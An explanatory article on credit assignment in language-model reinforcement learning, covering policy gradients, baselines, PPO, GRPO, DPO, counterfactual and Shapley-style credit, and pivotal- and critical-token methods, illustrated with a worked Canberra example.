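# Token-level and sentence-level credit assignment in language-model training

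## How a single score for a whole response trains every token

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many decisions produced a result. In language-model training, the decisions are the pieces of text the model writes, and the result is often a single number for the whole response, such as a rating of its quality or a check on its final answer. The common training methods apply that number to every part of the response, good or bad. Researchers have since proposed many ways to divide it among the parts, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey covering January 2024 to July 2026, counts 56 methods whose main contribution is credit assignment.

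A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The prompt and the part of the response written so far make up the prefix. From the prefix the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats with the longer prefix. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

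$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards, $\pi_\theta$ is called the policy.

### From imitation to scores

Training starts with imitation. Developers adjust the model's parameters to make each next token in a very large body of text more probable. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with example prompts and good responses. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the loss (the quantity training reduces) is the same as before, except that it covers only the response. Every position has its own target, the token in the example. But imitation cannot use a bad response, and a false word in an example is a target like any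 other.

To learn from bad responses as well as good ones, developers let the model write its own and score them. One source of scores is a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training fits the reward model $r$ to their choices with the formula

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

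When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers the first. If the first scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is about 88%. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, and adding 100 to every score would not change it.

The other common source of reward is a check that a program can run. For a math problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The result of such a check is hard to dispute, but it covers only the outcome, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step still earns a 1.

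### The Canberra example

Suppose a user asks for a few facts about Canberra and the model responds: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. It was founded in 1913. It lies in the state of Victoria. It is a fine place to visit." The first two sentences are true, the third is false because the city lies in the Australian Capital Territory, and the fourth is a harmless opinion. Suppose also that a reward model gives the response 0.2 because of the false location, while good responses to this prompt get 0.8 or more. (All scores in this example are invented.) The score alone doesn't show which sentence lowered it, since a response with the right location and a wrong date might also have received 0.2.

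Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, make this complaint about preference training in general. They add that people find it hard to compare responses when each one mixes good and bad parts.

They call a whole-response score "sequence-level". Some other papers, especially on translation, call it "sentence-level", because the output there is often one sentence long. From here on, "sentence-level" means a separate score for each sentence, and "response-level" means a single score for the whole response. The Canberra response has four sentences, so it would get four sentence-level scores in this sense but only one in the translation sense.

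### The policy gradient

Training should raise the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. For one prompt that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

where $R(x, y)$ is the score. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest. The score of a given text does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

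$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second form is an average over responses drawn from the policy, which a computer can approximate by drawing a few. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

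This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE (1992) is the method that follows it directly. Each term in the sum pushes one token's log-probability up or down, and the same $R(x, y)$ multiplies every term. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes the same update but also divides by the response's length.

Reinforcement learning often credits an action only with the rewards that come after it, but this doesn't give early and late tokens different credit when the whole response gets a single score. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the problem as a sequence of decisions in which every token earns zero except the last, which earns $R$. The rewards from any token onward therefore add up to $R$.

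The same score therefore sets the weight of all thirty or so tokens in the Canberra response. Real responses are much longer. Zhang puts solutions to grade-school mathematics problems at around 500 tokens and reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Zhang considers equal credit crude but workable for the shorter responses. Equal weights still change the tokens' probabilities by different amounts, because each weight multiplies a different gradient.

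### Subtracting a baseline

The Canberra response's raw score of 0.2 is positive, so the update makes every one of its tokens slightly more probable, even "Victoria". Better responses get a larger push, and since probabilities must sum to one, they gain probability at the expense of worse ones in the long run. But the update from any single batch of samples is a noisy estimate of that long-run effect.

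The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. Write $s_t$ for the prefix $(x, y_{<t})$. As long as $b$ depends only on the prefix and not on the token chosen next, its average contribution is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = b(s_t) \sum_{a} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

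The sum runs over all possible next tokens $a$. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of that total is zero. If $b$ depended on the chosen token, it could not be factored out of the sum, and the argument would fail.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce the noise in updates without changing their average. In a toy case, a policy with one parameter chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. The first token earns a reward of 11 and the second earns 10, so a single sample gives an update of +5.5 or −5.0, and the average is +0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, the first token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and the second gives −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25. The average is unchanged, and in this case the update no longer varies between samples.

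With a baseline of 0.7 for the Canberra prompt, the weight on the response becomes 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. This negative weight penalizes every token in "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as heavily as it penalizes "Victoria".

A baseline can also vary with the prefix. The weight $R - b(s_t)$ then differs between tokens of the same response, but the average update does not change. The natural choice of baseline is the value, which is the expected final reward from each prefix. Some methods estimate it with a learned value function. The reward minus this baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better a choice is than the policy's average choice at that point.

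The proof assumes that the policy being trained also generated the samples. In large systems, one program generates the responses and another updates the parameters, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Engineers correct for this by multiplying each term by the ratio of the two probabilities, usually capping or clipping the ratio so that no single term dominates. Han and Hu show that once the ratio is capped, adding a constant to every reward does change the average update, so a baseline can introduce some bias in practice.

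### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, takes several update steps on the same batch of responses. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the response was written, and clips that ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, PPO stops pushing up a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and stops pushing down a token with a negative advantage after a fall of more than 20%. PPO normally uses a learned value function, so advantages differ from token to token even though the reward model scores the whole response once. Xu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which only the last token receives that score and every token carries a small penalty for drift from the starting model.

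Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value function, which in PPO is another large model to train and hold in memory. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). Here is the calculation for the Canberra response and three others to the same prompt, again with invented scores, which have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

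| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra response with "Victoria" | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.67 |
| Second response | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| Third response | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| Fourth response | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.00 |

The four advantages sum to zero, which partly protects true sentences from unfair penalties. If all four responses are equally long and open with "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the first update pushes those tokens down once and up three times, and the pushes cancel. But if "It was founded in 1913" occurs only in the first response, its tokens take the full −1.67.

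Many GRPO runs use right-or-wrong rewards, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the method in this form. If a checker gave 0 to the Canberra response and 1 to the other three, the advantages would be −1.73 for the Canberra response and +0.58 for each of the others. If all four passed or all four failed, every score would equal the mean, so the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

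A baseline should not depend on the tokens chosen, but the group mean does, because it includes the response's own score. Han and Hu show that this affects only the scale of the advantages. The mean of the other three scores, 0.867, does not depend on the response's own tokens and gives the Canberra response an advantage of −0.667. That is 4/3 of the −0.5 in the table, and the same factor applies to all four responses, so changing the step size can compensate for it. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division. Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so tokens have equal weight within a response but not between responses of different lengths. In Lambert's demonstration, where two responses have the same advantage, each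 token gets a gradient of 0.25 in the four-token response and 0.14 in the seven-token response.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. It works from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one, $y_c$, to the other, $y_r$. Let $h(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$ above its level in the starting model, $\pi_0$:

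$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

DPO then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to the starting model. This is the reward model's formula with $\beta h$ in place of the score. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with one common weight for all their tokens. Suppose the preferred response is the Canberra text with "the Australian Capital Territory" in place of "the state of Victoria". The two texts are identical up to "It lies in the", so everything before that point drops out of the subtraction, and the two true sentences escape the penalty. The last sentence does not quite escape, because its prefix differs. And if the two responses differ from the first word, nothing need cancel, and DPO pushes down the true sentences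 of the rejected response together with the false one.

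## What it means to credit part of a response

The credit given to part of a response is the difference in score between that response and a version without that part, so it depends on which other version is chosen. How much "Victoria" lowered the score of the Canberra response, for example, depends on whether the other version stops before that word, names another state or gives the right location.

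Zhang defines this difference for any unit, from a token to a sentence. Let $s$ be the prefix, $a$ the unit that the policy wrote, and $a'$ a reference unit drawn from a distribution $q$ that the researcher chooses (it may hold a single alternative). Let $\rho$ be the rule for everything afterwards: where the rest of the text comes from, what scores it, and how chance enters. In slightly simplified notation, the credit is

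$$\Delta(a; q, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim q,\, \rho}[R \mid s, a']$$

Positive credit means that the actual unit did better than the reference. Changing $q$ or $\rho$ defines a different number, rather than giving a better or worse estimate of the same one.

### The choice of reference

The next example varies only the reference for the span "state of Victoria" and keeps the rest of the Canberra response fixed. The original scores 0.2, as before, and the other scores are again invented.

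| Reference | Resulting sentence | Score | Credit of "state of Victoria" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It lies in the. | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Blank | It lies in the \_\_\_. | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Likely alternative | It lies in the state of New South Wales. | 0.2 | 0 |
| Corrected version | It lies in the Australian Capital Territory. | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Deleting the false phrase gives it positive credit, because this reward model scores a broken sentence even lower than a false one. Replacing Victoria with New South Wales doesn't reveal the error, because both are equally wrong. Comparing the sentence with a corrected version exposes the error, but someone has to know the correction.

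Researchers compare part of a response against different references. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) replaces one token with a padding token, a meaningless filler, and measures how far the model's probabilities for the final answer shift. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks a span of reasoning and measures the drop in the probability of the answer. Matteson's *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compares the sampled token with the best alternative token and has the model generate new continuations after each.

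The credit assigned to a word depends partly on what replaces the words that are removed. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) divides credit for a model's choice among the words of the prompt, using 16 flight tasks and the model Qwen 3.8 27B. Words classed as attributes received a median 19.1% of the total absolute credit when underscores replaced the absent words, and 24.6% when empty strings did, although the full prompts were the same. Models seldom encounter text with missing words, so part of any change may come from the oddness of the edited text. Edits that read naturally have a related problem if the model would not have written them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that such edits had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks, compared with alternatives resampled from the model.

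One way to avoid artificial text is to draw the reference from the policy itself. If the policy also writes the rest, the second term of the formula is the value of the prefix, $V(s)$, and the credit becomes the advantage. Suppose that after "It lies in the" the policy writes "Australian Capital Territory" five times in six, which scores 0.8, and "state of" plus the name of some state once in six, which scores 0.2. The value at that point is 0.7. Choosing "state" lowers it to 0.2, so "state" gets a credit of −0.5. The tokens "of" and "Victoria" get 0, since every state is equally wrong. A person correcting the text would probably circle "Victoria", but this reference assigns the negative credit to "state", two tokens earlier.

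Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a reasoning step as its advantage. They estimate it by sampling 50 continuations from each point between steps and counting how many reach a given answer. In one solution to a competition geometry problem, the model wrote two steps suggesting that it might have made an error. One left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while in the other the model found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, which raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

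A step with zero advantage can still be necessary. Du and colleagues imagine a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in its reasoning. The line that works out a subexpression then has zero advantage, although a wrong value there might have led to a wrong answer. They accept this result because the line didn't improve on what the policy was already going to achieve. The same step could earn nearly full credit if it were compared with a wrong line instead. Deciding which steps to delete requires a different reference from deciding which choices to reinforce.

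### Keeping or rewriting the later text

The credit of a token depends just as much on whether the text after it is kept or regenerated. Suppose a solution reads: "12 boxes of 4 eggs make 48 eggs. Half of them break, so 24 are left." If we replace 48 with 46 and keep the rest, the final answer is still 24, so "48" gets zero credit. If the policy regenerates the rest, it may halve 46 and answer 23, or it may correct the multiplication and answer 24. If it answers 24 40% of the time after "46" and always does after "48", the credit of "48" is 1 - 0.4 = 0.6.

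Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, object to both rules. Text that is kept may still contain the information that the edit removed, as "24" does here, and a new continuation may compensate for the edit. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes credit from resampling as a total effect, which combines a sentence's direct influence with its influence through later sentences. Keeping the later text excludes the indirect influence. The total effect is usually the relevant one for training, because a policy that makes a different choice will also write a different continuation. Macar and colleagues point out a separate problem with the rewriting rule, which is that the model may write a deleted step again a few lines later.

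Li and colleagues leave the text unedited and train a copy of the model to make one step improbable after its prefix, then compare the copy with the original. The prefix and a candidate answer stay fixed, and the score is the absolute change in the answer's average log-probability per token. The score has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a helpful step from a harmful one. The extra training could also damage more than the targeted step. However, accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar whether they had suppressed high-scoring or low-scoring steps, so general damage probably does not explain the difference between the two groups.

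### Two changes that work only together

The examples so far change one unit at a time, but correcting "It lies in the state of Victoria" requires both removing "state of" and replacing "Victoria" with "Australian Capital Territory". Removal alone gives "It lies in the Victoria", which still names the wrong place. Replacement alone gives "It lies in the state of Australian Capital Territory", which is false because the territory is not a state. Let $v(S)$ be the value of the sentence after the set of changes $S$, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then $v(S) = 1$ only when $S$ contains both changes.

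The best-known rule for sharing a joint result is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. For $n$ units (here, changes) in a set $N$, the share of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also give the formula as a procedure: put the units in a random order, add them one by one, and record how much the value rises when unit $i$ arrives. The average rise over all orders is $\phi_i$. Here there are two orders, and in each the change that comes last earns 1, so each change gets one half. Other reasonable rules disagree:

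| Rule | Removing "state of" | Replacing "Victoria" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make each change alone in the original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Make the changes in reading order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Undo each change alone in the corrected sentence | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The disagreement comes from an interaction between the changes, whose size is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing) = 1$$

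All four rules would agree if this quantity were zero. Because it is not, they disagree, and further measurement cannot show which one to use, since every value of $v$ is already known. The choice depends on the purpose. An editor deciding whether one change is worth making by itself needs the top row, while someone dividing a fixed reward needs shares that add up to that reward.

The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, units with equal contributions get equal shares, a unit that never changes the value gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. But this uniqueness holds only once $v$ is fixed, and $v$ depends on what replaces an absent unit. Sundararajan and Najmi show that different choices give very different results. A common choice is to average over the absent features given the present ones. In one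 of their examples, the function is $y^2$, which does not depend on $x$, yet this choice gives $x$ and $y$ about 11.25 each because the rare value $x = 5$ occurs only with $y = 5$. Similarly, if the policy filled the gaps in text, "State of" could get credit from a reward model that scores only the place name, because "State of" makes certain names likely. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace absent units with empty spaces, although they regard sampling from the policy as ideal.

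Steps also interact in real reasoning. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in a reasoning step and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed, first with the earlier steps intact and then with their numbers altered too. They found that the two effects could differ for the same step, which would not happen if steps contributed independently, so they average the sizes of the two effects. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average effect above 0.3.

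Treating the whole sentence as the unit removes the ambiguity in the Canberra case. The only change is then from the false sentence to the true one, and it gets a credit of 1. Equivalently, the false sentence has a credit of −1 relative to its correction. However, a score for the sentence does not show which words to change. Sentences can also interact. If the next sentence were "The state is famous for its beaches", correcting the location would leave "the state" with nothing to refer to.

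### Predictions, uncertainty and salience

Several quantities that are cheaper to compute also go by the name of credit or importance. One is the change in predicted reward. As Zhang describes it, the method RUDDER (2019) trains a model to predict the final reward from an unfinished sequence, and credits step $t$ with

$$c_t = \hat{R}(s_{0:t}) - \hat{R}(s_{0:t-1})$$

where $s_{0:t}$ is the sequence up to and including step $t$. In the sum of these credits the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the last prediction minus the first. If each prediction equalled the true value of its prefix, $c_t$ would be the advantage. A learned predictor, however, may rely on coincidence. Suppose that responses with wrong locations in its training data often began "Canberra, the proud capital". Its prediction would then fall at "proud", even if replacing that word changed nothing.

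Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures the policy's uncertainty about the next token. It is high when many tokens are about equally likely, and it is calculated without using the reward. A token that the policy was certain to write has zero advantage, since the policy's average choice was that same token. But a high-entropy token does not necessarily deserve credit. After "It is a", the policy may be unsure whether to write "fine", "lovely" or "pleasant" although all three lead to the same score. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens used to plan a solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Training only on high-entropy tokens can still be useful because it limits updates to places where the policy has a real choice.

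Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next result. Cao and colleagues point out that these weights cannot mark a token as harmful because they are never negative. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which removing high-attention tokens often had little effect, while removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused severe failures.

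Gradient salience measures how much the output would change if a token's numerical representation moved very slightly, whereas a substitution replaces the word. The two can give different results in the hard case. Let $d$ go from 0 to 1 as "state of" is removed, let $w$ go from 0 to 1 as "Victoria" is changed to the right name, and let the value be $d \times w$. Making both changes raises the value from 0 to 1. But $d$ and $w$ are both 0 in the original text, so the derivative of the value with respect to each is also 0, and salience doesn't identify either phrase as needing correction.

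*GRAIL* (2026) weights tokens in training by gradient salience and finds the highest weights in the first and last tenths of the reasoning. The paper attributes this pattern to gradients concentrating around logical failures. Token position could explain it more simply, because every later token can attend to the opening tokens, and the closing tokens come right before the answer. The paper's own account of attention supports this simpler explanation.

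Li and colleagues compared their own score with signals such as attention and entropy on 50 correct solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model. They deleted the lowest-scoring steps under each measure and asked for the answer again. Accuracy generally stayed higher with their score than with attention or entropy, especially when they deleted many steps.

Another signal comes from telling the model whether a solution was correct. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) presents a solution after a prompt saying that a checker judged it either correct or incorrect, and measures how each token's probability shifts. The two prompts mostly shifted probabilities in the same direction, though opposite prompts might be expected to cause opposite shifts. The paper concludes that the shifts measure sensitivity to the prompt rather than a token's contribution to the answer.

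### When a comparison identifies credit

Even a well-defined contrast may be impossible to estimate from the available data. Zhang states two propositions on this, and the positive one applies when a researcher can restore the state before the unit. From that state, the researcher runs one branch with the actual unit and one with a reference from $q$, and averages the differences in reward over repeated runs. The average is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both units are possible in that state and keep the same meaning, and if both branches share the continuation policy, stopping point, scoring and treatment of chance. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce the noise without changing the target.

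Unbiased estimates can still be imprecise. With a pass-or-fail reward, a success rate near 50% and 50 continuations per branch, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.25/50 + 0.25/50} = 0.1$. Du and colleagues call a step consequential only if its advantage exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, so one such comparison could not reliably show whether a step is consequential. They gain precision by assuming that the value is constant except at a few jumps, which lets them pool samples from neighbouring steps.

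The negative proposition shows that a record of text, actions and rewards may not determine even the sign of credit. Suppose a log contains the same question many times. The assistant sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from memory, and it always succeeds. A hidden condition $Z$, equally often 1 and 0, determines which it does. Two different worlds fit this log:

| Hidden $Z$ | Logged action | Logged reward | World A: reward of the other action | World B: reward of the other action |
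|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Memory | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The credit of searching relative to memory is +½ in world A, where searching always works and memory fails half the time. It is −½ in world B, where memory always works and searching fails half the time. No analysis of the log can distinguish the two worlds, however many entries the log has.

The danger is smaller for a response written by one model without tools, because anyone with the policy can return to "It lies in the" and try another token. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes this argument for teams of language-model agents: when the text is the full state, a researcher can run the alternative. Matteson shows that feeding the same text back into a model reproduces its internal state only approximately, so in practice the text is not quite the full state.

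Researchers who have only stored responses must also assume that, given the state, the choice of unit was unrelated to how well each option would have done, and that both options had some chance of occurring. Comparing responses that contain "It was founded in 1913" with responses that lack it can easily violate the first assumption, because the responses may also differ in many other ways.

From the propositions Zhang derives four tiers of evidence.

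| Tier | What the researcher does | What an author may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Restored-interventional | Returns to the same state and runs both versions | The unit changed the expected reward by this much, against this reference and under this continuation rule |
| Observational-causal | Compares logged cases with matching states | The same kind of effect, if the stated assumptions about the log hold |
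| Model-relative counterfactual | Has a model imagine what would have happened | The effect that this model predicts |
| Predictive or proxy | Computes a signal associated with the outcome | The signal predicts the reward or helps training, not that the unit caused the result |

HCAPO, a 2026 method in which a language model rereads a finished record and proposes alternatives, belongs to the model-relative tier. Learned value predictors, AI judges' scores and entropy are proxies unless someone checks them against real continuations. The tiers limit what can be claimed about a method's credit scores. They do not rank methods by usefulness, so a proxy may still train a policy well.

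*Beyond Uniform Credit* reports that reversing its weights made training worse for models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, and takes this as confirmation that the weights capture "genuine causal structure". By Zhang's rule, this result shows only that the weights are useful. The causal evidence comes from the masking, and it supports a narrower claim about how the probability of the answer changes when a span is replaced with a mask.

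## Replacing one token or term and measuring the change

To estimate the credit of a single token, a researcher cuts the response just before it, keeps the original token on one branch and forces an alternative on the other. The policy writes $K$ continuations on each branch, and a program checks every final answer. The difference between the two success rates is the token's estimated credit, which Matteson writes as

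$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(s_t, a, c_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(s_t, a', c'_k)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix, $a$ is the original token, $a'$ is the alternative, and $c_k$ and $c'_k$ are the continuations. $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In the egg problem, the true credit of "48" against "46" is 0.6. With $K = 4$, a run might produce four right answers after "48" and two after "46", which gives an estimate of 0.5. No run could produce 0.6, because every estimate is a multiple of 0.25.

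Chance matters more than the coarse steps. If the true success rates on the two branches are $p$ and $p'$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K} + \frac{p'(1-p')}{K}}$$

When both success rates are near one half, the standard error of the estimated credit is about 0.35 at $K = 4$, 0.18 at $K = 16$ and 0.09 at $K = 64$. If the original token and the alternative each lead to a right answer half the time, the true credit is zero. The estimate would still be at least 0.5 in absolute value in 29% of cases at $K = 4$, but practically never at $K = 64$.

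Testing every token with the larger $K$ requires generating a lot of text. A solution of $T$ tokens needs $K$ continuations from each position, and each continuation is on average about half as long as the solution, so the total is roughly $KT^2/2$ tokens. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 581,425 extra tokens per solution for grade-school problems at $K = 64$, and 7.6 million for competition problems. By this formula, those totals correspond to solutions of about 135 and 490 tokens. The same test on one of DeepSeek-R1's 23,000-token responses would take about 17 billion tokens. Testing only at sentence boundaries would take far fewer.

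### Before and after a token

Many studies don't force an alternative. They compare the success rate just before a token with the rate just after it, which gives the token's advantage. The two measurements are related. Let $p$ now be the probability that the policy gave to the token, $Q_a$ the success rate after it, and $Q_o$ the average success rate after the other tokens that the policy might have written. The success rate before the token is $V = pQ_a + (1-p)Q_o$, so

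$$Q_a - V = (1-p)(Q_a - Q_o)$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and leads to success 20% of the time, while the other tokens lead to success 80% of the time. Compared with a forced alternative, the token's credit is −0.6. Its advantage is only −0.06, because the policy was very likely to write that token, so $V$ already reflects its low success rate. In general, a token with probability $p$ can't change the success rate by more than $1 - p$. A researcher who looks only at changes along the response will therefore overlook bad tokens that the policy nearly always writes.

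### Pivotal token search

Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, was trained partly on preference pairs that differ in a single token. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) call the method for finding such tokens pivotal token search. They illustrate it with GPT-4o's solution to a competition problem that GPT-4o initially had a 31% chance of solving. They estimated the chance of success after each token by sampling 529 continuations. The chance rose sharply when the model wrote "negative", although "product" was more probable at that point. It fell again when the model later wrote "(a" instead of the much more likely "(b".

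To avoid testing every token, the search first estimates the chance of success at the start and end of the solution. If the two differ by less than a set threshold, it stops. Otherwise it splits the solution in two and repeats the test on each part, until every segment either shows a small change or contains only one token. A single token that still shows a large change is pivotal. In a solution of 512 tokens with one pivotal token, nine halvings isolate it, so the search needs 11 estimates instead of 513.

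If the estimates are accurate, every token that the search returns is pivotal, but the search can miss others. Suppose one token raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7 and another, ten positions later, lowers it back to 0.3. A segment containing both shows no net change, so the search doesn't split it further and misses both tokens. Abdin and colleagues guarantee that the search finds every pivotal token only when the chance of success moves in nearly one direction throughout the solution. The GPT-4o example doesn't meet that condition because the chance of success rises and later falls.

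The original prompt and the text before a pivotal token then become the prompt of a preference pair. The preferred response is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it. Abdin and colleagues took both tokens from continuations they had already sampled. They used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard questions. The training set had 76,552 pairs from mathematics, 37,886 from programming and 132,859 from multiple-choice questions.

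Training on these pairs, with a little safety data, raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% on the MATH competition problems and from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A round of training on whole-response pairs gave 77.6% on MATH and 52.4% on GPQA. But the whole-response pairs came from other prompts and a different labelling process, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using single tokens.

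A rejected token is not necessarily a mistake. In one example, the model can either cross-multiply an equation or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often after cross-multiplying. Another model, or the same model after more training, might do better with the second method.

### Critical tokens

Lin and colleagues sampled 64 continuations after every token of wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B to find where each solution becomes hopeless. Their critical token is the first one after which no continuation reaches a correct answer, provided that the success rate stays below 5% after all later tokens. In their opening example, the critical token is "owed", and replacing it with "paid" makes a correct answer much more likely.

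They found a token that met both conditions in 199 of 200 wrong solutions and took this as evidence that critical tokens exist. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every wrong solution ends with no chance of success, so there must be a first token after which that chance stays at zero.

Their replacement experiment is more informative. They barred the model from writing the critical token, had it choose another token from its own probabilities, and let it continue. About 30% of single attempts then reached the right answer, and on more than 90% of the problems at least one of 64 attempts did. With the critical token, both figures were zero by definition. That zero is slightly too low, because they used the same samples to select the token and to score it. A token with a true success rate of 4.5% would produce 64 failures in a row about 5% of the time. But this bias is too small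 to explain the rise to 30%.

The experiment had no control in which the researchers replaced some other token. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) includes one, but it finds critical tokens differently, by paraphrasing the question and checking how strongly the model's prediction at each position departs from the written token. Replacing the critical tokens improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

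Lin and colleagues found that critical tokens differed from human-marked errors in 65% of the grade-school solutions and 87% of the competition solutions. In the competition solutions, the critical token came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. It can come earlier when a harmless-looking word commits the model to a bad approach, and later when the model could still have corrected the marked error. Of the 100 critical tokens in the competition solutions, 31 were operators, 25 were numbers and 23 were function words.

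Later studies changed the definition. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, start from correct solutions and call a token critical if replacing it with the model's second choice and replacing it with the third choice both lead to a wrong answer. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, object to looking for a success rate of exactly zero. If the rate falls from 80% to 3% at one token and reaches zero at a later one, Lin and colleagues' rule selects the later token, although the earlier one caused nearly all of the drop.

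Ko and colleagues look for large drops instead. They sampled 64 continuations at each position in solutions by seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They call a token a "cliff" if the success rate falls by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. This threshold is higher where the estimates are noisier, whereas pivotal token search uses a fixed one. Even with shortcuts, the sampling took 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 solutions, or about two and a half hours each.

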